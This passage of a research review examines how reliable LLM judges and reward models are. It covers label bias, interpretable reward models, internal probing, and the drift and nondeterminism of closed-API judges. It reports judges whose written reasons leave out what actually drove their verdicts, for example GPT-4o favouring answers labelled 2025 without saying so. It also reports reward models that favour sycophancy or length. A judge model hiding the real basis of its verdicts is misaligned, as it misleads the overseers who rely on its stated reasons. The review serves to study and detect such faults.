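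The study also tested a prompt that makes the judge collect evidence before scoring. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't edit these notes afterwards and must base its scores and verdict on them alone. With this prompt, Gemma declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with them. Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs, but a judge that calls almost everything a tie gives few other verdicts that a label could change. The result therefore doesn't show that the prompt would protect a judge from the influence of labels when one summary is better.

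Asking for structured reasoning without fixing the evidence first made the judges easier to mislead. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards that summary under the plain prompt, 9% to 14% under a prompt that told judges to consider the same four criteria, and at most 2% under the evidence-first prompt. Under the criteria prompt, 48% to 70% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, for example by treating length as detail.

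The study reports that labels greatly changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations. This is hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would be only about 0.5 apart under the paper's formula.

Larger judges' explanations also leave out what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six general judges on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of stories. They gave the texts in each pair false labels, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. They measured how far the judges' choices followed the labels and how often the judges' explanations mentioned them. The table shows some of the results for dates.

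| Judge | Material | Shift towards the text labelled 2025 | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | 29 points | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |

When judging answers to a scientific question, it can be sensible to prefer a recent one, but the explanation should then mention the date. GPT-4o's explanations never did. Gemma's and Qwen's often did for answers but rarely or never for stories, although the date affected their choices between stories almost as much.

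The judges also mentioned factors that had little or no effect on their choices. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its reasons on the question-and-answer pairs and Gemma in 25%, but the labels shifted Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. Someone who relied on the written reasons would have missed GPT-4o's preference for recent answers and might have overestimated the effect of ethnicity on Qwen's verdicts.

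Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that open models are more likely than closed ones to mention such influences. However, Llama 3 70B is open and never mentioned the dates, so the difference may depend more on how developers trained Gemma and Qwen. All six judges are also fairly old, and the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. Judges that reason at length before deciding might do better.

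A stricter test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model as the observer, shows it an input, the output and the explanation, and has it predict the output for a new input. If a judge explains that it marked an essay down for lacking sources, the observer should predict a higher mark for a version with sources. Users can run this test on a closed judge too, because it needs only the judge's outputs.

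Written reasons can still help people find faults. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people and a judge rated how faithfully a model had interpreted what speakers said. Where the judge gave much lower scores than people did, its explanations often criticised the interpretation for adding something "not explicitly stated". This suggested that the judge was grading faithfulness as closeness to the speaker's wording. The researchers could check that hypothesis against the scores, which supported it, since the judge also gave top marks to interpretations that repeated the topic but added little meaning.

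### Training judges to give better reasons

Many specialised judges learn to write their verdicts through reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found that such training can make a judge's reasons worse. They used GPT-5 to split experts' written explanations of their preferences into separate points. A judge listed its five most important reasons before its verdict, and another model matched them with the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't count several times.

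The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also found:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $n_k$ is the number of points the experts made about example $k$, and $S_k$ is the total score for the matches. A judge that fully matches three of four points scores 0.75 on that example.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second response because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that the second didn't mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, but o3 found three of the experts' four points while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised the emojis and accepted the heading "Under 100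 Characters" without checking the length. Across the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models tested was only about 0.4.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 judges in two ways. They rewarded one version only for reaching the correct verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict received little reward if the reasons matched poorly.

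| | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, same kinds of task | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict reward. For the 30-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 82.0% and 75.7%. The reasons improved much less on creative writing, where the combined reward raised rationale consistency only slightly above its starting level.

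Whether a judge's reasons agree with those of experts is a separate question from whether they are faithful to how it reached its verdict. o3-mini may have chosen the second advertisement because of its emojis and heading, in which case its reasons were poor but faithful. A judge could also learn to list the points experts usually make without using them to reach its verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. The higher accuracy under the combined reward suggests that the reasons do influence the verdict, but accuracy may also have risen because the experts' comments contain more information than a single choice.

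*R-Align* (2026) similarly rewards a judge only if its verdict is correct and a second model finds that its analysis agrees with a reference. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the reasons are valid and consistent with the verdict, without using reference explanations. When several attempts reach the same correct verdict, the judge learns to prefer the best-justified one. Accuracy, counting only verdicts that were correct in both orders of the answers, rose by as much as 14.8 percentage points. This training discourages contradictions between reasons and verdicts, but a judge could still choose a verdict first and then compose a valid reason for it.

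### Scores that split into named parts

With a separable score, the explanation can't come apart from the verdict in this way, because the judge calculates the verdict from the parts. Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 0.4 and length a weight of 0.3, and two answers are equal on everything else. Answer A scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for length, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9:

$$A = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

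$$B = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.51$$

B leads by 0.21 on length and trails by 0.08 on correctness, so it wins by 0.13 only because it is longer. If the user sets the weight for length to zero, A wins by 0.32 to 0.24. The user has found a fault and corrected it without retraining the judge, but this works only if the correctness score doesn't itself rise with length.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe how they built ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started with a reward model based on Llama-3 8B, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a linear formula that predicts 19 ratings from its final hidden state. The ratings came from eight datasets and include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to set how much each rating counts. For example, safety can get a large weight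 when a request might lead to dangerous advice and almost none when the prompt is a mathematics question.

Most of the 19 ratings turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, so removing the verbosity rating would have left much of the length bias in place. The researchers therefore subtracted some of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

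They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight for prompt *x*. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Because they depend only on the prompt, two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights, and the gap between their scores splits exactly into 19 contributions. The correction for length is less certain, since the correlation may return on material unlike UltraFeedback.

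This structure didn't make the judge less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. It nearly matched a 340-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 89.3. Some of the improvement probably came from more training data.

The paper doesn't test whether each of the 19 scores measures what its name suggests. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and adds that some of ArmoRM's concepts repeat one another and that their labels are unevenly spread across datasets. CB-RM, the model it proposes, also multiplies concept scores by weights that depend on the prompt. CB-RM is a "concept bottleneck" because all the information about an answer has to pass through ten named concepts, including honesty, safety and readability,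 before it can affect the reward.

The researchers trained CB-RM on labels from GPT-4o, which compared pairs of answers on each of the ten concepts. Labelling every pair is expensive, so they used CB-RM's uncertainty to select the labels likely to reduce it most. CB-RM learned the concepts faster with these labels than with randomly chosen ones, but its accuracy at predicting which answer people would prefer stayed about the same.

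Laguna and colleagues present this as a success, because the concepts improved without reducing preference accuracy. But models with worse concept scores predicted preferences about as well, so the accuracy of the total score can't show whether the part called "honesty" measures honesty. Someone has to test that part separately, as this study did, and even then the test shows only whether it matches how GPT-4o judges honesty.

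The researchers also warn that the results depend on which language model supplies the hidden states. They used Llama 2 7B because it came out before UltraFeedback. In models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during training, the hidden states already mixed the concepts together, and extra concept labels didn't help.

### Adding up the scores of several judges

Another way to get a separable score is to ask several judges about different qualities and combine their answers. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, prompted language models to act as ten judges, each of which scored one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. They then fitted a generalised additive model, which passes each judge's score through its own smooth curve and adds up the results:

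$$f(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} f_j(s_j)$$

The curves can show, for example, that raising truthfulness from 1 to 2 matters more than raising it from 3 to 4. A user can plot all ten curves and see how much each judge contributed to a score. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network in which the effect of one judge's score could depend on the others. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the target scores that a method explains. R² is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

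| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Scaled mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

In this test, the additive model predicted scores almost as accurately as the less readable neural network. The target scores came from a language model rather than people. It simulated 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and each answer's target was the score from one character chosen at random. When the target was instead the average of all 14 scores, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695, so much of the variation it had failed to explain came from disagreement among the simulated characters.

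The ten inputs also came from opaque judges. If an answer scores badly because the truthfulness judge gave it 1.2 out of 4, the additive model shows that, but not why the judge gave it 1.2. To learn more, the user has to rely on the judge's written reasons or study its internals.

Even so, the additive model showed that the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for uses where safety matters. They measure importance by statistical significance, which reflects how confident they can be that a judge has an effect but is a poor guide to how large the effect is. A user who saw this result could look more closely at the harmlessness curve or treat harmlessness as a separate requirement.

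The researchers also distorted the judges' scores, for example by making the judges harsher. The simple mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the additive model stayed fairly stable. They attribute this stability to the model learning each judge's scale during training. If so, a user would have to refit it whenever a judge's severity changed.

### Building a judge from internal features

Named scores require someone to decide in advance which qualities matter, whereas researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for them in the network's activity. The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each can play a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite the hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, while losing as little information as possible. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea.

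Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made such features part of a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on the hidden states of a Llama 3 model at its middle layer and discarded the layers above. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, this gave 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features:

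$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly feature *i* is active, and $w_i$ is its weight, learned from ordinary preference pairs. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM needs no ratings of individual qualities. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random numbers, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned features help the judge.

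The researchers then tried to change the judge's preferences. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, and other rewards barely changed. Some of that stability was certain, because changing a weight can't affect an answer in which the feature is inactive. The small gain for bad answers to the same safety questions is more informative, because it suggests that the feature responds to something about good answers. The paper reports the change in rewards but not whether the judge then chose the right answer more often.

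### Testing what changes the reward

Researchers can also study reward models that nobody designed to be interpretable. Nadaf used a software library to examine two models with 8 billion parameters each, ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model that predates those of Liu and colleagues. The library finds a direction for a concept, such as agreement, by comparing the hidden states for texts that show the concept with those for texts that don't. It then adds some of that difference to the hidden state for another answer and measures how the reward changes.

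| Direction added | Change in Skywork's reward per unit | Change in ArmoRM's reward per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +1.002 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | +0.911 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | +0.847 | +0.0079 |
| Confidence | +0.766 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | +0.711 | +0.0063 |

The effects in ArmoRM look tiny partly because its rewards are on a much smaller scale. On pairs that tested helpfulness, the average gap between the better and worse answer was 6.4 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. One unit of the helpfulness direction raised the reward by 13% of that gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM, a small difference. For agreement, the figures were 16% and 4%, so Skywork seems more responsive to it. Verbosity slightly lowered ArmoRM's reward, which is consistent with its correction for length.

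Nadaf's library also calculates how much each internal part contributes to the final sum. This is called attribution, and it can be misleading. In one Skywork comparison, a part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60. The library then replaced each part's activity with the activity that the worse answer produced, a method called activation patching. Patching that part of the last layer made almost no difference, while patching the corresponding part of the first layer changed the reward by 30.31. Later layers build on the first, so changing it affects all of them, whereas other parts of the network can often compensate for a change near the end.

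Across three comparisons for each model, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three comparisons are too few for a precise figure, but they show that a large contribution doesn't prove a part is important, so testing its importance requires changing the part.

### Whether the names fit

Even a feature that clearly affects the score may have the wrong name. For SARM, GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and then named it. It called one feature "Ethical considerations", and two of the paper's three examples fit, as they concern privacy and respect for others. The third is a routine closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. Someone who increased this feature's weight to make the judge more ethical might also make it reward polite endings. Another feature, "Derogatory and offensive",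 was active for a mild joke about beer and sausages.

Skywork's directions have a similar problem. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet adding either one raised the reward. Adding the verbosity or agreement direction also raised it, but when Nadaf compared pairs of actual answers, Skywork gave lower rewards to the longer and the more sycophantic ones. Those comparisons used only two or three pairs each, so the answers may have been unusual. All these directions may also partly capture something else, such as how fully developed an answer is.

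A user can test a feature's name on new examples, just as they would test a judge. If a feature is supposed to detect ethical considerations, it should be active for ethical discussions that GPT-4o didn't see when naming it and inactive for polite endings. The probes in INSPECTOR would need similar checks, because a probe can predict a grade for logic without showing which information in the hidden state it uses.

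### What inspection has found and fixed

The clearest practical success is ArmoRM's correction for length. The researchers found a fault in the named scores and changed the formula to reduce it. SARM's developers changed how strongly their judge rewards safe answers without retraining it. Nadaf proposes removing the agreement direction from Skywork's final weights but has not tried it, so it is unknown whether the edited judge would be less sycophantic or just worse at grading.

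None of these studies shows that looking inside a judge reveals faults that ordinary testing would miss. Zhilin Wang deleted repeated letters from the answers in JudgeBench and found that a Skywork model depended on the benchmark's format. This did not require examining the model's weights. Marioriyad and colleagues swapped two labels and found that GPT-4o had a preference for recent answers. Both methods work on closed judges as well as open ones.

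Open weights give users more ways to fix a fault they have found in a judge. They can reweight a feature, subtract the effect of length or retrain the judge on better labels. With a closed judge, they can change the prompt, adjust the scores afterwards or switch to another model.

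## How judges behind closed APIs change, disappear or fail to repeat

Users can learn a lot about a closed judge by testing it from outside, but their findings hold only as long as the company that runs it keeps the same model under the same name.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%.

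The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed the popular reading of the paper's first version as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The paper's primality test used only prime numbers, and its measure of code failed any program with extra text around it. When the commentators tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. Both versions seemed to be guessing, and only their usual guess had changed.

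The figures above come from a revised version of the paper, which addresses part of this criticism. It adds 500 composite numbers and reports code results with the extra text removed, where GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%. The March score of 84.0% on prime numbers still seems to contradict the commentators' finding, but the two groups chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about two thirds would have been divisible by 2 or 5, which is easy to spot. The commentators used only numbers with no factor below 30.

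None of Chen and colleagues' tasks involved grading, but one result matters for judges. When told to answer yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter. A program that expected a judge's verdicts in that exact format would have rejected nearly all the June answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had similar trouble with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. He could not read about 24% of its verdicts in a pilot study, and then used an API setting that forces the model to keep to a format.

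OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side under dated names. The comparison therefore shows what would have happened to a user whose API name switched from one version to the other, rather than revealing a hidden change.

### Four kinds of instability

Four things can disrupt a series of scores from a closed judge. The company may point an alias, such as "gpt-5-mini", at a newer model. It may retire a snapshot, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", so requests to it fail. It may keep the name but change something around the model, such as a safety filter or the hidden instructions that accompany each request. Even if the company changes nothing, the model may give different verdicts on the same input.

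| Event | What the user can see | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new model | Release notes or a version name in the response, if the company provides them | Call a snapshot instead |
| The company retires a snapshot | An announced date, then failed requests | Look for another host, or rescore old outputs with a new judge before the date |
| The company changes serving, filters or hidden instructions | Often only the changed verdicts | Almost nothing, except with an open model on the user's own machines |
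| The same model gives different verdicts | Disagreement between repeated runs | Repeat and average, or run an open model with suitable software |

### When an alias moves

Snapshots protect users from changes to the model behind an alias, but only if the company offers them and explains which names are fixed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation and APIs of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offered model names containing a date or version, but only five documented a snapshot that users could pin, so that they could keep calling exactly that version. Only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases pointed to.

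For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues accessed INSPECTOR's teacher model through the API name "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek's release notes show that the model behind this name changed across ten releases in nineteen months. Google and Anthropic also say that their aliases move to newer versions. Groq, which hosts other companies' models, says it automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

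A model's name doesn't always show whether the model behind it can change. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for snapshots that it says will not change. Someone choosing a judge therefore has to read the documentation for that name, and many developers may not. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to pin a model's version among nine recurring faults in software that uses language models.

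### When a snapshot disappears

Pinning a snapshot works only until the company retires it. OpenAI describes a model as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced its retirement. OpenAI emails affected customers and lists the dates in its documentation.

The notice before a shutdown can be short compared with the length of a research project. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company gave users of "chatgpt-4o-latest" three months' notice in November 2025 and users of "codex-mini-latest" two months. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide on a technology blog, the company's minimum is now three months for its chat and Codex variants and as little as two weeks for preview models. OpenAI can also shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons.

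OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, on 11 December 2026. Someone who adopted it as a judge at launch could repeat an annual evaluation only once before then. OpenAI will also shut down the small version, "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07". In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working afterwards and which model it would then call. Migrating a judge this way would be risky, because if the alias moved to a newer model, the software would run without errors but the scores would come from a different judge.

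Another host may keep a model available after its developer stops serving it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere stopped serving one of its Command R snapshots eleven months before Bedrock's retirement date for it. These extensions give users time to score old outputs with both the old judge and its replacement, but only a copy of the weights provides a permanent judge.

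### Changes behind a fixed name

A snapshot name normally refers to a fixed set of weights, but a judge's verdict also depends on the system around them. The API provider may add hidden instructions to the prompt, filter the input or output, or choose how much computation each request gets. It may also quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Any of these choices can affect a score without changing the name the user sees.

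Abraham and Bucknall found clear differences between companies that serve the same model. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Such a filter might block the harmful answers that a safety judge has to grade. Together AI states that it serves the open model GPT-OSS-120B in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose which format it uses. A model's name therefore doesn't fully specify a judge, though these examples don't show that any host changed its settings partway through an evaluation.

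Users would have trouble finding out about such a change. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but at most four describe how the behaviour of an existing model has changed. None lets outsiders verify that the system answering them is the one described in the company's published safety evaluation. Even when the API returns a model name that includes a date, the user has to trust the company that the name is accurate.

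Better records are technically possible. Replicate, another hosting company, labels each model version with a hash (a code calculated from its contents) and keeps old versions available, so a user who records the hash can later request exactly the same version.

One person scored the companies, and a second checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a low score means public information is missing and isn't evidence of misconduct. Their audit therefore shows how easily a company could change a judge unnoticed, but not how often companies do this.

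### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output, but often it doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding and to the way servers combine requests. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result:

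$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first calculation, 0.1 is so small compared with $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, usually with much smaller rounding errors than this.

Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. The fastest way to divide the additions among a processor's cores depends on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can make the model choose a different one. The rest of its answer may then diverge, because the model is continuing from a different text.

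Researchers asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A similarly small difference in a judge's reasoning could lead it to a different verdict.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. The serving software also has to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26.

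LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this method that users can turn on with one setting in SGLang, a program for serving open models. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, ordinary serving produced up to 18 different outputs for the same text, while the new mode produced only one. The new mode was about 34% slower on average. At its release in September 2025, it supported dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but not yet mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Dense models include Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on which developers have built many of the small judges discussed so far.

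A user who wants identical results must also keep the hardware and software the same, since a different processor or software version may round differently. Results probably vary less with reward models than with judges that write explanations. Rounding can alter the last digits of a reward, but this changes the preferred answer only if two rewards are almost equal, and a reward model writes no reasoning that could diverge.

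### How many verdicts change on a rerun

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured the effect on a pinned judge, using 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge, an April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers at temperature zero, once in each order, and gave a verdict each time on a five-step scale from −2 to 2. A positive average of the two verdicts counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average as a loss and zero as a tie.

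Yorke ran this judge three times on the same day. GPT-4.1 mini's total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between any two runs. The total stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 outcomes moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

The judge reversed the winner on only 2.0% of prompts, and the rest of the 21.2% were changes into or out of a tie. The scoring rule caused part of the instability because it counted a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Treating these cases as ties lowered the 21.2% to 19.3%.

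Outcomes changed most often in close calls. When the judge had called a tie in a separate run, the outcome changed on a rerun 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for the strongest preferences. Yorke chose two models for their similar strength, so a comparison between a strong model and a weak one would probably be more stable.

In other studies, the rate of changed verdicts varied with the judge and the test. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud service, at temperature zero and with the reported model version unchanged. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, so a cheaper judge isn't necessarily less repeatable. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) found that a judge of software migration changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero.

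The output format may explain part of the difference. When Yorke's judge returned only a label, with no reasoning before it, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun. This fits the rounding explanation, because a shorter output gives the model fewer chances to diverge. However, the label-only version under the original criteria also omitted other instructions, and it called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. Its results were more repeatable partly because it called more ties, and Yorke had no human labels to show which version was more accurate.

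Whether the instability matters depends on how people use the verdicts. A total over hundreds of prompts may be reliable enough to compare two models even if a fifth of the outcomes change, but still too imprecise for a crowded leaderboard. Yorke's three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same sets of top models in all ten runs, but two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

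The risk is greater when a single verdict has consequences, for example when it becomes a training label or decides whether a person reviews an answer. Repeating the judgment shows which cases are close. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and publishing how often its verdicts change. On an API, five runs cost five times as much as one. A small judge on one's own machine can repeat its verdicts exactly in a deterministic mode, at a much lower cost.

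### Detecting a changed model from outside

A judge's answers vary even when the model stays the same, so two different verdicts on two dates don't prove that the model changed. A tester has to check whether answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date.

One way to detect a change in a judge is to compare the distributions of its outputs. Suppose a tester sends a judge the same pair of answers 100 times in March and 100 times in June, at a temperature above zero, and it chooses answer A 50 times in March and 65 times in June. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester mixes all 200 verdicts, divides them at random into two groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of at least 15 appears in about 5% of these divisions, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. Testing more prompts would give stronger evidence.

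Some APIs also return token probabilities, which can reveal smaller changes. Suppose the probability of verdict A falls from 0.62 to 0.55. At temperature zero the judge still chooses A, so its verdict hides the change. If the tester could see only sampled verdicts, the number needed from each date would be approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 770$$

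where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Reading the probabilities directly takes far fewer requests. The tester still needs several readings from each date, because batching makes the probabilities fluctuate too.

Abraham and Bucknall cite several detection methods, including Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2025) and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026) by Chauvin and colleagues. All such tests need reference outputs for comparison. For an open model on someone else's server, the tester can produce these by running the original weights. For a closed model, the tester must have collected them before the change.

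A test can also miss changes that affect only the kinds of prompt it leaves out. A test made of arithmetic, for example, wouldn't detect a new filter for medical questions. If the outputs do differ, the tester can't tell from the difference alone whether the company changed the weights, the hidden instructions or the numerical precision. The tester also needs examples with trusted grades to find out whether the judge has become less accurate.

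A judge can also look stable because the test was not sensitive enough to detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of drift don't state how small a change they could have detected. Among those studies, Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring ordinary variation, by giving the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice each. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. From March to June, 27% of the opinions changed, well above the variation within either version.

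Companies' terms can also discourage outside testing. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined either explicitly restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language that might cover benchmarking. A company that knew the test prompts could also keep its model's behaviour on them steady while the model's other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some private.

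### How much undisclosed change researchers have shown

Researchers have good evidence that the model behind an unpinned name can change, but much of it comes from the companies' own release notes. Studies that infer changes from behaviour are harder to interpret. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and found sudden shifts between March and April and between June and July. In the first shift, ChatGPT's F1 score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 58.1% to 48.2%. The shifts suggested that OpenAI had released new versions, but the scores alone couldn't confirm this.

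*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a more recent example, a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. OpenAI can point that name at newer versions, so a change of version could explain the result.

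An alias may also keep pointing to the same model for months. Yorke ran the GPT-4.1 judge under an unpinned name in May and again in August 2026. About 19% of outcomes changed between those runs (calculated by subtracting two of the published figures), compared with 21.2% between runs of the pinned snapshot on a single day in October. The results show no sign that the judge changed over the summer, although that much variation could hide a small change.

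Companies openly move aliases and retire snapshots, and a fifth of a pinned judge's outcomes can change within a day. These are reasons to keep one's own judge whether or not companies also secretly alter dated snapshots. None of these studies shows a company doing so, but outsiders have few ways to rule it out.

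## What replacing a judge does to the scores

Users have to replace a judge when the company that provides it retires it, and many switch earlier because a newer model looks better. The new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, prefer different answers, or fail to tell good answers from bad ones. Each problem needs a different response, and the average score doesn't show which one has occurred.

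### Three ways for the scores to change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, by Zhang and Yang, treats a judge as a measuring instrument with parts that can change separately. Version *v* of the judge gives an output *x* the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big)$$

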